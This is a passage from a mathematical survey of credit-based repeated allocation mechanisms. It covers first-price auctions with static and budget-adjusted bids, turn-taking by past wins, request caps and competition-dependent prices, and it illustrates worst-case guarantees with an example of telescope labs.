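with equality at x = 1. (If x is above B, she neither wins nor pays, and the inequality still holds.) Now add this up over all wanted rounds until she runs out. Her payments come to αT. The opponents' bids in those rounds come to about αT at most, since wanted rounds are a random fraction α of all rounds. She has therefore won at least (0.707 − 0.121)αT ≈ 0.586αT rounds, the same fraction as in the first case.

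The equality at x = 1 also explains the choice of B. The highest bid the opponents can sustain in every round is 1. Against that bid, she wins a fraction 1 − 1/B of her wanted rounds if her credits last, and this rises with B. Her average payment per win is (1 + B)/2, so if her credits run out she wins only 2/(1 + B), which falls with B. The two fractions are equal when B² − 2B − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is B = 1 + √2.

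Random fluctuations add an error here too. Lin and colleagues simultaneously bound the fluctuations in the agent's spending, her utility and the opponents' spending, and the resulting loss per round is of order √(log T / T).

The telescope lab wants 100 nights. The table shows roughly how many of them it wins on average if its opponents bid the same amount every night until their budgets run out.

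| Opponents' bid each night | Fixed bid of 2 | Uniform random bid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 83 |
| 1 | 50 | 60 |
| Just over 2 | 50 | 62 |
| Just over 2.41 | 50 | 63 |

The fixed bid gives the same result in every row because the lab can never afford more than 50 nights. The random bid averages only 1.21 credits, and its result differs most from the fixed bid's in the first row, where the opponents do nothing. Always paying a high price can be expensive against harmless opponents, even if the strategy does well against the worst ones.

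### Why static strategies stop at 0.6

Lin and colleagues also show that changing the distribution of the random bid cannot help much. As α approaches 0, no static strategy secures more than 0.6 of ideal utility for the on-off agent. She has to bid high often enough to make blocking her expensive, but bidding high too often uses up her credits.

Suppose an agent's static strategy secures a fraction λ of her ideal utility. If the opponents bid x ≥ 1 in every round, she wins at most a fraction 1 − F(x)/x of her wanted rounds, so F(x) is at most (1 − λ)x. For λ = 0.6, this bound means that she must bid at least 1 in 60% of her wanted rounds and at least 2 in 20% of them, and that her average bid, y, is greater than 1.

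Now let the opponents bid exactly y in every round until they run out, after about T/y rounds. From then on she wins every wanted round she can pay for, at an average price of y. Before that, only her bids above y win, so she pays more than y for each win. Let E be the expected amount by which her bid exceeds y, counted as zero when it does not. There are about αT/y wanted rounds before the opponents run out, so she pays an extra (αT/y)·E in total. All her payments have to fit into her budget:

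y · (number of wins) + (αT/y) · E ≤ αT.

Dividing by αT·y gives λ ≤ 1/y − E/y². The requirement on F(x) puts a lower limit on E, because she must exceed every level x above y with probability at least 1 − (1 − λ)x. Adding up these probabilities from y to the point where they reach zero gives

E ≥ (1 − (1 − λ)y)² / (2(1 − λ)).

Putting this into the previous inequality, one gets

λ ≤ 1/y − (1/y − (1 − λ))² / (2(1 − λ)).

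She would like to choose the average bid y that makes the right-hand side largest, which is given by 1/y = 2(1 − λ). The right-hand side then equals 1.5(1 − λ), so λ ≤ 1.5(1 − λ), which means λ ≤ 0.6. When λ = 0.6, her average bid would be 1.25.

The uniform bid is therefore within 0.015 of the best that any static strategy could secure for a small share. This limit applies only to this auction and to bids that ignore the remaining budget. Bids that adjust to the remaining budget can exceed it, as Csóka's result on the fair floor implies. Changing the auction's rules can also help. In their later work on competitive subsidies, Lin and colleagues argue that letting agents choose their bids freely gives opponents too much freedom, and they reach 0.625 with a rule that only lets agents request the item or stay out.

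### An opponent strategy that works against every bidder

In the argument for 0.6, the opponents must know the agent's bid distribution to bid her average. Lin and colleagues also construct a strategy for the opponents that doesn't require this knowledge. It limits any bidder, including one who changes her bids over time, to about 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632 of her ideal utility.

This matches the cap that comes from counting rounds, but counting rounds does not tell the opponents what to bid. The new strategy does, and it is quite simple. In every round, the opponents draw a bid at random from a fixed distribution. When α is very small, the probability that their bid is at most b is

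1 / (e − (e − 2)b), for b between 0 and (e − 1)/(e − 2) ≈ 2.39.

The agent bids 0 with probability 1/e, or about 37% of the time, and otherwise bids an amount up to 2.39. The average bid is 1, so the agent can expect their credits to last to the end even if they win every round.

Suppose the agent bids b in a wanted round and, to be generous, wins all ties. Her probability of winning, q, is given by the formula above, and her expected payment is bq. Multiplying out the formula gives eq = 1 + (e − 2)bq, or

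q = 1/e + ((e − 2)/e) · (expected payment) ≈ 0.368 + 0.264 · (expected payment).

She wins about 37% of her wanted rounds for free, and each credit she spends buys another 0.264 wins, whichever bids in this range she uses. Bids above 2.39 cost more without winning more often. Since she has on average one credit per wanted round, she can win at most 0.368 + 0.264 = 0.632 of these rounds. Randomising or saving credits for later does not help, because this rate is the same for every bid and in every round. One of her best replies is to bid e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58 in every wanted round. This fixed bid does well here because the opponents do not respond to it. If they knew about it, they could hold her to well under half.

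For larger shares α, the limit is 1 − 1/e + α/e plus a vanishing error, which is about 0.669 when α = 0.1. This is slightly above the 0.651 that the fair floor gives the on-off agent with that share, so unless α is small, the strategy is not quite the worst the opponents can do.

### When everybody uses the random bid

Real competitors are unlikely to coordinate against one agent, so the outcome when everybody uses the same robust strategy also matters. Lin and colleagues simulated this for groups of n agents, with n from 2 to 30. Each agent had an equal share 1/n and valued the item at 1 with probability 1/n and otherwise at 0. They averaged the results of ten runs of 100,000 rounds each.

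When all agents made fixed bids of 2, each got about half of her ideal utility. This is no more than the guarantee, even though no agent was trying to hurt the others. Every item costs 2 credits and the agents together have only one credit per round, so they can buy items in only half of the rounds. With 30 agents, somebody wants the item in about 64% of rounds, so the credits run out after roughly 78% of the rounds.

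When all agents used the uniform random bid, each got close to 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n of her ideal utility, the most that any allocation could give all of them. That is 75% for two agents and about 64% for 30. The agents' credits last for all or nearly all of the rounds in this case. In a large group, the winning bid averages about 0.89 credits per round, counting rounds without bids as zero, so the agents can buy almost every item that any of them wants. In a third set of runs, one agent used the random bid while the others bid 1 in every round regardless of their values, and she got at least the guaranteed 2 − √2 of her ideal utility.

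The simulations use only the on-off values that are hardest for the guarantee, and their hostile opponents follow only one strategy, but the proof covers all other strategies. The good result for the random bid also depends on every agent sticking to it. In a large group, about 11% of the credits are left over at the end, when they are worthless, so each agent could win more rounds by bidding somewhat higher.

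## Bids that follow the remaining budget: securing the whole fair floor

An agent with a static strategy bids in the same way whether her opponents have saved their credits or wasted them. In September 2026, Csóka proved that she can secure more in the same first-price auction if she adjusts her bids to her current share of all remaining credits and to the number of rounds left. Against every coalition of the others, her expected total utility is then at least

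T·φ(α, D) − ρ(T),

where φ(α, D) is her fair floor per round and ρ(T) is a loss that grows more slowly than T. If the process is long enough, she secures almost the whole fair floor. The loss depends on her value distribution D but not on her share, and she needs no information about what the others want.

For the telescope lab that can use one night in ten and has a share of one tenth, the fair floor is 65% of ideal utility. The static random bid guarantees about 59%.

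### How each round moves the shares

Suppose m rounds are left and our agent holds a fraction α of all remaining credits. A single combined opponent again holds the other 1 − α. Doubling everyone's remaining credits and all later bids would not change who wins, so α and m describe her position completely, and we can state bids as fractions of all remaining credits.

If she wins with a bid of b, her share becomes (α − b) / (1 − b). If she loses to a bid of e, it becomes α / (1 − e).

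For example, suppose she holds 100 of the 1,000 remaining credits. If she wins and pays 2 credits, she has 98 of 998, or 9.82%. If the opponent wins and pays 2, she has 100 of 998, or 10.02%. Nobody receives the winner's payment, but it raises the loser's share. Her share falls nine times as much when she pays as it rises when the opponent pays the same price, because the opponent's share is nine times hers.

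### One round as a small auction

To choose a bid, she has to compare the value of the current item with what her credits could get her later. Csóka starts from a guess that the proof later confirms: with m rounds left, a share of α is worth about mφ(α) in future utility. (D is fixed from here on, so it can be left out of the notation.)

Each bid is a small fraction of all credits, roughly 1/m, so the share moves very little in one round. One can then replace the curve φ by its tangent at the current share. Write φ′(α) for the slope and let μ = (1 − α)φ′(α). Winning with a bid of b costs her about

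B = mμb

in future utility. If the opponent wins with a bid of e, let Y = mμe. Her future utility then rises by about αY / (1 − α).

This gives a one-round game, which Csóka calls the tangent game. The agent sees the rank r of her draw, which is worth Q(r) to her, and chooses B while the opponent chooses Y.

- If B is greater than Y, she gets Q(r) − B.
- Otherwise, she gets αY / (1 − α).

With ten equal agents, α / (1 − α) is one ninth, so the game works like an auction for money in which the nine losers split the winner's payment equally. In the real auction, the winner's credits disappear instead, which gives the losers' credits more buying power.

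She also gets about (m − 1)φ(α) from the later rounds, whatever happens in this one. If she can secure φ(α) in the tangent game, her total is mφ(α), which matches the guess.

### The bid that makes the opponent's choice irrelevant

She can secure exactly φ(α) with a bid that rises with her rank. Call it B(r), and suppose that the opponent bids B(t), the amount she would bid at rank t. She wins when her rank is above t and loses otherwise, so her expected payoff is

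∫ (Q(r) − B(r)) dr + (α / (1 − α)) · t · B(t), with r running from t to 1.

Consider what happens if the opponent raises t slightly. She loses the item at ranks just above t, where she was getting Q(t) − B(t). In return she gets the loser's compensation at those ranks, and the compensation also rises at all the ranks where she was already losing. The best bidding rule is the one for which these changes cancel at every t. It is

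B_α(r) = ((1 − α) / α) · r^(−1/α) · ∫ Q(s) · s^(1/α − 1) ds, with s running from 0 to r.

For a share of 1/n, her bid is 1 − α times the expected value of the highest of n independent draws from her distribution, given that all of them have rank r or lower. She therefore always bids less than the item is worth to her.

Her payoff is the same for every t, so we can calculate it at t = 1, where she always loses. There it is αB_α(1) / (1 − α), which equals φ(α). If the opponent bids more than B_α(1), she still always loses but her compensation is larger, so her payoff is at least φ(α) whatever the opponent bids.

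She converts B_α(r) back into a bid in the real auction by dividing it by mμ, which gives the fraction of all remaining credits she should bid.

### Values uniform on [0, 1]

If her values are uniform on [0, 1], her value is equal to its rank, and the fair floor is φ(α) = α / (1 + α). The integral in the formula is easy to work out, and

B_α(r) = r · (1 − α) / (1 + α).

The slope φ′(α) is 1 / (1 + α)², so μ = (1 − α) / (1 + α)². Dividing by mμ gives her bid as a fraction of all remaining credits:

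r(1 + α) / m.

With 1,000 rounds and 1,000 credits left and a share of 0.1, the agent bids 1.1 credits for an item at the top of her distribution and 0.55 for an average one.

The opponent's bid does not affect the agent's payoff in the tangent game. If the opponent bids what the agent would bid at rank t, the rounds the agent wins contribute (1 − t²) · α / (1 + α) to her payoff, and the compensation contributes t² · α / (1 + α). The sum is α / (1 + α) for every t.

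The bid is also the right size for a group. Suppose n equal agents all use it while their shares are still 1/n. The agent with the highest rank wins, and the expected highest rank is n / (n + 1). The expected winning bid is therefore

(1 + 1/n) · n / (n + 1) / m = 1/m

of all remaining credits, which is exactly the amount available per round. The same holds for any common distribution, because Csóka proves that μ equals the average of B_α(r) when r is the highest of n ranks. The static random bid, by contrast, leaves some credits unspent in a large group.

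Shares drift apart over the rounds, but this has little effect on spending in the uniform case. On average, two agents with shares of 0.6 and 0.4 spend 1.004 times the credits available per round, and two with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 spend 1.056 times.

### The opponent's best mixed bid

The opponent can hold the agent to φ(α) in the tangent game by drawing a random rank s with cumulative distribution function s^(1/α − 1) and bidding B_α(s). For a share of 1/n, this is the distribution of the highest of n − 1 independent uniform ranks, so the combined opponent does best by imitating n − 1 competitors who have the same distribution as the agent and use the same bidding rule.

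Against this mixture, an agent whose draw has rank r and who bids as if its rank were t wins with probability t^(1/α − 1). Raising t slightly changes her expected payoff in proportion to Q(r) − Q(t), so she gains when t is below r and loses when t is above r. Her best reply is therefore t = r, the bid she was already using. It wins with probability r^(1/α − 1), the same as under the weighted-rank rule that defines the fair floor.

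When n identical agents with equal shares all use this bid, each faces the mixture that is worst for her, and none gains by bidding differently in the tangent game. A defensive strategy can therefore also be reasonable among identical competitors. Csóka argues informally from this that symmetric play should give each agent only about her security level.

An agent with a share of 1/n cannot secure more than her fair floor in this auction. If she could, n identical agents could all do so at once, and together they would exceed the largest possible total. For other shares, Csóka has the combined opponent repeat the mixed bid, adjusted to the current shares. He shows that this limits the agent to Tφ(α) plus an error of order log T if her values are bounded.

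For an on-off agent who wants the item exactly as often as her share allows, the mixed bid reduces, as α approaches 0, to the random bid that Lin, Hall and colleagues (2025) constructed for the opponents, which has a maximum of about 2.39 credits. Csóka's opponent also adjusts to the remaining budgets. When the agent's share is 0.1, this adjustment lowers the limit on her utility from 0.669 of her ideal utility to 0.651, which is her fair floor.

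### From one round to the whole process

The tangent game covers one round and is only approximate. To get a guarantee for all T rounds, Csóka works backwards from the end.

Let L_m(α) be the utility that the agent aims to secure with m rounds left and a share of α, with L_0(α) = 0. Suppose she can secure L_(m−1) at every share after the current round. To secure L_m(α), she then needs a bid for which her expected utility in this round, plus L_(m−1) at her new share, is at least L_m(α) against every bid by the opponent. If such a bid exists for every m and α, she can secure L_T(α) by using it in each round.

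Csóka takes L_m(α) = mφ(α) − R_m, or 0 if this is negative, where R_m accumulates the errors from the last m rounds. The tangent bid passes the test if R_m grows enough in each round to cover the approximation error. There is no need to predict what the opponent will do later, because the agent can secure L_(m−1) at whatever share results. Random bids and secret coordination do not help the opponent either, because a bound that holds for every single bid also holds for every mixture of bids, provided that the opponent has to choose before learning anything about the agent's current value.

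The size of the error depends on how strongly φ curves. In one round the share moves by roughly 1/m. Following the tangent instead of the curve therefore misjudges φ by something like 1/m², and with m − 1 rounds still to come, the total effect is about 1/m. Adding this up over the whole process gives a multiple of

H_T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/T,

the harmonic number, which grows like the logarithm of T.

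If the agent's share is tiny or only a few rounds are left, the formula can give a bid larger than her remaining credits. In Csóka's proof she then bids nothing, which is safe because the level she has to secure in such positions is 0. For uniform values this happens when fewer than 8 rounds are left or her share is below 4/m, so an agent with a tenth of the credits would stop bidding 40 rounds before the end. A real agent would presumably spend her remaining credits, since they are worthless after the last round.

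### What the adjustment changes

The telescope lab shows what the strategy does differently from a static one. On a night it can use, its rank r is random between 0.9 and 1, and with a share of 0.1 its bid is

3.52 · (1 − (0.9/r)^10)

times the credits available per remaining night. At the start, there is one credit per night, so the lab bids a random amount between 0 and about 2.29 credits. This looks much like the static random bid, which is uniform between 0 and 2.41.

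The difference appears once a lab has overspent or held back. Suppose that after 250 of 1,000 nights the other labs have spent 500 credits and our lab has spent none. Our lab now holds 100 of the remaining 500 credits, a share of 0.2. The remaining credits average 0.67 per night, and the larger share lets our lab bid up to 4.16 times that amount, or about 2.8 credits. Opponents who have been blocking it with bids of 2 now have to pay more to block it completely, while their own budget is running low.

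If the opponents save their credits, the number of credits per remaining night goes up, and so do the lab's bids at any given share. The lab could win with lower bids, but it has no way of knowing whether the opponents will use their saved credits against it on later nights.

The table compares the two strategies against opponents who bid the same amount every night until their credits run out. The lab wants 100 of 1,000 nights. The figures for the budget-following bid come from the tangent approximation and leave out the losses.

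| Opponents' bid each night | Static random bid | Budget-following bid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83 | 65 |
| 1 | 60 | 65 |
| Just over 2 | 62 | 65 |
| Just over 2.41 | 63 | 65 |

The second column of results is flat for the same reason the opponent's choice does not matter in the tangent game. An agent with this strategy gets exactly her fair floor as long as the opponents bid no more than her highest bid. In the first row, the lab wins every night it wants for about 650 nights, paying more and more towards the end, and then runs out of credits.

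Against opponents who hardly compete, the static random bid does considerably better than the budget-following bid, and so would almost any strategy that adjusted to their low bids. The budget-following bid raises the worst case by a few nights but gives up 18 nights in the easiest case. An agent with good reason to think the others aren't trying to block her might not want to make that trade.

### How large the losses are

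Csóka gives three bounds on the loss, depending on the distribution.

*Well-behaved bounded distributions.* The loss is at most a constant times H_T if φ has a bounded second derivative all the way down to a share of 0. Uniform values satisfy this condition, and so does every distribution with finitely many possible values. The constant is

2MK + 2LK²,

where M is the highest possible value, L is the largest size of the second derivative, and K is M divided by φ′(1), the smallest slope of φ.

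For bounded distributions in general, φ can curve more and more sharply as the share approaches 0, so the share at which the agent has to stop bidding is larger. The loss is at most 40MK·√T. Csóka leaves open whether a logarithmic loss is possible for all bounded distributions.

If the agent's values are unbounded but have a finite average, she treats every value above some cap as equal to the cap and then uses the strategy for bounded values. A higher cap discards less of her highest values but increases the constant in the bounded case, so she raises the cap slowly as T grows. The loss is then o(T), so the loss per round goes to zero, though possibly very slowly. If her values also have a finite variance, the bound on the loss is of order T^(5/6).

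For uniform values, M = 1, K = 4 and L = 2, so the logarithmic bound is 72·H_T. The next table applies this bound to an agent with a share of 0.1. The last column gives what she secures by bidding one credit in every round.

| Rounds | Fair floor in total | Proved bound on the loss | Secured by the theorem | Secured by bidding one credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91 | 539 | 0 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 705 | 204 (22% of the floor) | 500 |
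| 100,000 | 9,091 | 870 | 8,220 (90% of the floor) | 5,000 |

The theorem guarantees nothing at 1,000 rounds and only starts to guarantee something at about 7,500. The crude strategy of always bidding one credit has the better proved guarantee until about 18,300 rounds, which is 50 years of nightly auctions or about two years of hourly auctions like the one at Mirage. The general √T bound is much weaker in this example. It would be 160·√T, which exceeds the whole fair floor until about 3.1 million rounds.

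An agent's fair floor shrinks with her share but the loss does not, so agents with smaller shares need more rounds before the bound guarantees them anything. With uniform values and a share of 0.01, this takes about 87,000 rounds.

The bound is much weaker for the telescope lab. Its φ has a slope of only about 0.005 at a share of 1, because an agent who wants the item only one night in ten and already has nearly all the credits gains almost nothing from more of them. This makes K about 193 and the constant in front of H_T roughly 950,000, so the bound guarantees nothing for about the first 290 million rounds. Selective bidding is most valuable to on-off agents like this one, but for now the theorem gives them a useful guarantee only in the limit of many rounds.

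All of these figures are proved bounds, and the strategy's actual losses may be much smaller. The proof assumes the worst possible error in every round and uses constants that hold for every share from 0 to 1. But an agent who starts with a tenth of the credits may never come near a share of 1, where the lab's slope is so small. Simulations or a sharper analysis could show how large the losses really are. For now, an organisation with a few thousand rounds cannot use the theorem alone to tell its members what they are sure to get.

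### Ideal utility and the 0.6 limit

The fair floor is always more than 1 − 1/e (about 0.632) of an agent's ideal utility, so the budget-following bid secures every agent at least this fraction in the limit of many rounds, whatever her distribution.

This exceeds 0.6, the limit for static strategies when shares are small. In their work on competitive subsidies, Lin and colleagues attributed that limit to free bidding, but Csóka's theorem shows that free bidding alone does not cause it. In the same first-price auction, opponents who bid just as freely cannot hold an agent to 0.6 if she adjusts her bids. The limit applies only when the opponents bid freely and the agent follows a fixed rule.

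Lin, Onyeze and colleagues point out in *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation* (2026) that when requests lose their value unless somebody serves them at once, no other allocation rule can guarantee n equal agents a larger worst-case fraction.

The competitive-subsidy auction secures slightly less, 0.625 rather than 0.632, but the agent's strategy is simpler. She requests the item whenever her value is in the top α of her distribution, without calculating B_α(r) or tracking anyone's credits.

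### What the agent has to know

The budget-following bid relies on four assumptions, and a real process may break any of them.

The agent must know m, the number of rounds left, because her bid is proportional to 1/m. If the process stops early or runs longer than planned, she will have too many credits or too few at the end. Fikioris and colleagues study a turn-taking rule without bids whose guarantees hold at every round, so nobody needs to fix the number of rounds in advance. However, its worst-case fraction is only about one half for small shares.

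She must also know her own distribution D to rank her draws and compute the slope of φ, but the organisers do not need to know it. This is an advantage over an earlier mechanism by Csóka, which secures the same fair floor but requires every agent to report her distribution at the start. Csóka's mechanism also has a larger proved loss, of order √T · log T.

The agent needs to know the total number of credits remaining, so either budgets or winning bids must be public. If only the winning bids are public, she can subtract them from the initial total. If she can see neither, but all wins are worth the same to her, she can use the bidding rule of Fikioris and colleagues for budgeted auctions, which depends only on her own budget and payments. Its proved loss is larger, at up to 3√T wins, which is 95 of the 100 wins due to an agent with a share of 0.1 over 1,000 rounds. With public budgets, Csóka's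 bid for such an agent is the number of credits per remaining round, and the proved loss is 2·H_T, or about 15 wins.

The last assumption, that values are independent across agents and rounds, is the hardest to drop. The opponents must not be able to guess from past rounds, or from their own needs, when the agent's value is high. If a supernova makes several nights in a row valuable to a lab, the lab's first high bid reveals this to the others. Csóka notes that a single share would then no longer be enough to describe the agent's position, which would also have to include what everybody has learned about her future values.

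## Requests instead of bids: caps, turn-taking and prices that rise with competition

In a first-price auction, each agent chooses how much to bid, and an agent's opponents can use that freedom against her. They can bid just above a fixed bid, or match the average of a random one. Some allocation rules replace bids with requests. In each round, an agent either requests the item or stays out, and the organisers decide in advance how to pick a winner and set the price. Hostile opponents can then choose only which of them request the item in each round.

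The agent also has less to decide. Under all three rules in this section, she can request the item in her wanted rounds, when her value is in the top α of her distribution. As with static bids, the fraction of her ideal utility that she secures then equals the fraction of wanted rounds she wins, so proving a guarantee only requires counting wins.

This strategy is static, and under the best of the three rules it secures 0.625 of ideal utility. That is above the 0.6 limit for static bids and just below the 0.632 that Csóka's budget-following bid secures.

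### Taking turns by past wins

Dynamic max-min fairness is a form of turn-taking that uses no credits at all. Among the agents who request the item, it goes to the one with the smallest value of

(past wins + 1) / fair share.

A lab with a share of 0.1 and 5 wins has a score of 60. A lab with a share of 0.3 and 16 wins has a score of 56.7. The second lab has priority because its score is lower, even though it has won more often.

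Past wins work like spending, because every win lowers an agent's priority. Fikioris and colleagues make this precise by counting blocked rounds, in which another agent wins and would have won even if our agent had requested the item. For an agent with share α, at any point in the process,

blocked rounds ≤ ((1 − α) / α) · (her wins + 1).

To see why, take any other agent j and the last blocked round that j won. Since j had priority in that round, j's wins up to and including it, divided by α_j, were at most (her wins + 1) / α. So j won at most α_j · (her wins + 1) / α blocked rounds. The other agents' shares sum to 1 − α, so summing this bound over those agents gives the inequality.

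Now suppose she requests the item whenever her value is in the top β of her distribution, where β may differ from her share. Whether a round is blocked depends on the past and on the others' requests, but not on her current value, so she wins a fraction β of the unblocked rounds. If a fraction z of all rounds is unblocked, the inequality becomes 1 − z ≤ ((1 − α) / α) · βz, apart from a small constant, and therefore

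z ≥ α / (α + β − αβ).

Her utility per round is z times the ideal utility she would have with a share of β. With β = α, she secures 1 / (2 − α) of her ideal utility, or slightly more than half.

For the telescope lab, which has a share of 0.1 and wants 100 of the 1,000 nights, this is 52.6 nights. The proved loss doesn't grow with the number of rounds and is at most half a night here, so the lab can count on an average of 52 nights, whereas the proved bound for the budget-following bid guarantees it nothing over so few rounds.

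The other nine labs can hold our lab to about this level, but only by limiting their own requests. If they all requested the telescope every night, they would win so often that our lab would have priority whenever it asked. Instead, on about 47% of nights one of the nine should request it, and on the rest none should. All ten labs then win about 53 nights each, and the nine win just few enough to keep priority on the nights they request.

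### When turn-taking secures nearly everything

An agent who requests more often than her share allows wins more rounds, but she is also blocked more often and the rounds she wins are worth less on average. The best β depends on her distribution.

With uniform values and a small share, she should request much more often. If β is large compared with α, she wins nearly her full share α of all rounds. If β is also small compared with 1, she wins only in rounds where her value is near the top of its distribution. When α is small, β = √(2α) meets both conditions. Fikioris and colleagues show that this choice secures at least a fraction 1 − √(2α) of her ideal utility for shares up to one eighth.

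With a share of 0.1, the agent requests the item in 45% of rounds, and the formula for z gives her a utility of 0.069 per round, or 73% of her ideal utility. This is well above the 0.05 she can secure in the auction by bidding one credit in every round, but below her fair floor of 0.0909. With a share of 0.01, she secures 88% of her ideal utility.

Similar guarantees hold for any distribution whose density is bounded above and below. If the highest density is L times the lowest, she can secure 1 − √(2Lα) for small enough shares.

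An on-off agent should request the item exactly when she can use it. If she can use it with probability p, she secures max(α, p) / (α + p − αp) of her ideal utility. The table gives this fraction for a share of 0.1, with her fair floor for comparison.

| Rounds in which she can use the item | Secured by turn-taking | Fair floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 96% |
| 5% | 69% | 80% |
| 10% | 53% | 65% |
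| 20% | 71% | 89% |
| 50% | 91% | 99.9% |

The guarantee is weakest when an agent's needs exactly match her share. Fikioris and colleagues prove that, in this case, an agent with a small share cannot secure more than about half of her ideal utility under this rule.

Turn-taking also ensures that the item is used whenever somebody asks for it, because nobody can run out of credits. The organisers can reset the win counts at any time, for example when a new lab joins, though each reset adds another small constant loss. But if every agent in a large group requests the item only in her wanted rounds, more than a third of rounds have no requests, even if the agents would have had some use for the item.

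### Capping the number of requests

*Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* caps each agent's requests instead of counting its wins. Each agent gets about αT credits, and every request uses one credit whether it succeeds or not. If several agents request the item, the winner is drawn at random, using probabilities the organisers fixed in advance for every possible set of requesters.

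With two agents, this works as well as any rule could. If both are honest and have shares of 0.1 and 0.9, the draw favouring the smaller agent, described in the section on utility targets, gives each 91% of its ideal utility. Lin and colleagues point out that a hostile opponent cannot reduce this percentage, because the worst it can do is use all its requests, which an honest agent does anyway.

With more agents, hostile opponents gain by coordinating. Suppose ten labs have equal shares and each requester is equally likely to win. If k other labs request the telescope on the same night as our lab, they block our lab with probability k/(k + 1) using k credits, or 1/(k + 1) per credit. They therefore do best to request one at a time, which blocks our lab half the time. Colluding labs can take turns, whereas honest labs would sometimes request on the same night and use up credits competing with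 each other. The colluding labs have enough credits for 90% of nights, so our lab wins 1 − 0.9/2 = 55% of the nights it wants, compared with 65% among honest labs.

This figure applies only when there are many rounds. An agent's needs vary by chance, so the rule gives everyone spare credits equal to a fraction √(6 ln T / (αT)) of the basic budget. Over 1,000 nights, each lab gets 164 credits instead of 100. The nine other labs then have almost 1,500 between them, enough for one request every night and a second on nearly half the nights. Requests at that rate hold our lab to about 42 of its 100 nights. Over 100,000 nights, the spare credits are only 8% of the basic budget.

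### Why Border's theorem needs strengthening

When shares are unequal, drawing the winner uniformly from the requesters doesn't give all agents the same fraction of their ideal utility. Border's theorem, used earlier to show that the cap on ideal utility is attainable, gives the conditions under which suitable probabilities exist.

One can picture the proof as water flowing through pipes. Each possible set of requesters is a tank holding an amount of water equal to the probability of that set. Pipes run from each tank to the agents in its set, and each agent must receive a target amount. The theorem requires that no group of agents needs more water than the tanks connected to it hold.

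Some drawing probabilities therefore give every honest agent the full cap, 1 − (1 − α_1)(1 − α_2)···(1 − α_n) of her ideal utility. However, the theorem does not say which of the many possible choices are safe against collusion. Lin and colleagues give an example that is safe for honest play only. Ten agents have equal shares, and agent 1 wins

- with probability 1/10 if exactly one other agent requests the item,
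- with certainty if two or more others do, or if nobody else does.

If agent 1 does not request the item, the others have equal chances of winning it. When everyone is honest, the probability that nobody else requests the item is 0.387, and the probability that exactly one other agent does is also 0.387. Agent 1's chance of winning a request is therefore 0.387 + 0.039 + 0.225 = 0.651, the same as under uniform draws. But if the others take turns, they can ensure that exactly one of them requests the item in 90% of rounds. Agent 1 then wins only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% of the rounds in which she wants the item.

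Draws between two requesters thus matter most. Lin and colleagues strengthen Border's theorem by limiting these draws. If only agents i and j request the item, j may win with probability at most (1 + α_i)/2. In the water picture, this narrows the pipes out of the two-agent tanks. They prove that the narrower pipes can still carry the full flow for any shares, although for groups of five or more, the two sides of the inequality they need can be almost equal.

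With this limit, the most efficient way to block agent i succeeds with probability (1 + α_i)/2 per credit. Her opponents have (1 − α_i)T credits, so she secures at least

1 − (1 − α_i)(1 + α_i)/2 = 1/2 + α_i²/2

of her ideal utility, less an error that vanishes with T.

No choice of drawing probabilities does much better for everyone when shares are small. Suppose the others always take turns, each using her full number of requests. Agent i then wins α_i of her wanted rounds unopposed. In a further fraction α_j, she faces agent j alone. Now average the agents' winning fractions, weighting each agent by her share. In every pair, one agent's chance of winning is the other's chance of losing, so the average comes to

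1/2 + (α_1² + ... + α_n²)/2.

At least one agent cannot secure more than the average. With ten equal shares, that average is 55%, the same as uniform draws guarantee.

The rule is also hard to use with unequal shares. It needs probabilities for every set of requesters, and with 20 agents there are more than a million such sets. Lin and colleagues prove that good probabilities exist but have no general formula for them.

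### Prices that rise with competition

In their work on competitive subsidies, Lin and colleagues go back to charging only the winner, and they make the price depend on how many agents request the item. The winner is a uniformly random choice among the k requesters and pays

(8/3) · k/(k + 1) credits.

The price is 1.33 credits with one requester, 1.78 with two, and 2.42 with ten. An agent who has used up her credits can't make further requests.

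This price resembles the one in a first-price auction where every requester uses the static random bid. If each of k requesters bid a uniformly random amount between 0 and 8/3, the highest bid would average (8/3) · k/(k + 1). In effect, the rule places such a bid for everyone who requests the item, including the opponents, who can no longer choose their own bids.

The agent requests the item in every round in which she wants it. There are again two cases, depending on whether her credits last, and each gives 5/8. Lin and colleagues solve the cases with linear programs, but a direct calculation is enough for this price rule. In this calculation, b stands for 8/3.

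*Her credits last.* If k others request the item, she loses with probability k/(k + 1). In a round when she stays out, the same k requesters pay b·k/(k + 1) between them, which is b times this probability. So the opponents get the same amount of blocking per credit for every k. They cannot tell in advance which rounds she will stay out of. She stays out of a fraction 1 − α of rounds, and they have (1 − α)T credits, so k/(k + 1) can average at most 1/b over all rounds. She therefore wins at least

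1 − 1/b = 1 − 3/8 = 5/8

of her wanted rounds.

*Her credits run out.* When she and k others request the item, she wins with probability 1/(k + 1) and then pays b(k + 1)/(k + 2), so her expected payment is b/(k + 2). For every whole number k,

1/(k + 1) ≥ 2/(k + 2) − (1/3) · k/(k + 1),

with equality when k is 0 or 1. The left-hand side is her chance of winning. On the right, 2/(k + 2) is 2/b times her expected payment, and k/(k + 1) is 1/b times what the others would pay if she stayed out.

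Now add this up over her wanted rounds until her credits run out. Her own payments come to αT. As in the other case, the amounts the others would have paid come to at most about αT. She has therefore won at least

(2/b − 1/(3b)) · αT = 5/(3b) · αT

rounds. With b = 8/3, this is also 5/8 of her wanted rounds. A higher b would raise the first bound and lower the second, and they are equal only at 8/3. Random fluctuations again add an error of order √(log T / T) per round.

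The next table shows roughly how many nights the telescope lab wins on average, out of the 100 it wants, if the same number of other labs request the telescope every night until their credits run out.

| Other labs requesting each night | Nights won |
|---|---|
| None | 75 |
| One | 63 |
| Two | 65 |
| All nine | 66 |

The opponents again do best by requesting one at a time, but each request now costs them more than one credit on most nights, so they run out of credits after about 700 nights. Under the cap, a request always costs one credit, so their credits can last 900 nights.

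Lin and colleagues examined whether another price rule would secure more than 5/8. They considered all rules that draw the winner uniformly from the requesters and charge her a price that depends only on how many there are. They assumed that there are many equal agents and that either one or two opponents request the item in every round, so only the prices for one, two and three requesters matter. A computer search over a grid of possible prices found no combination that secures more than 5/8. This is good numerical evidence, though not a proof, that the rule that secures 5/8 is the best of its kind for an agent who requests the item in her wanted rounds.

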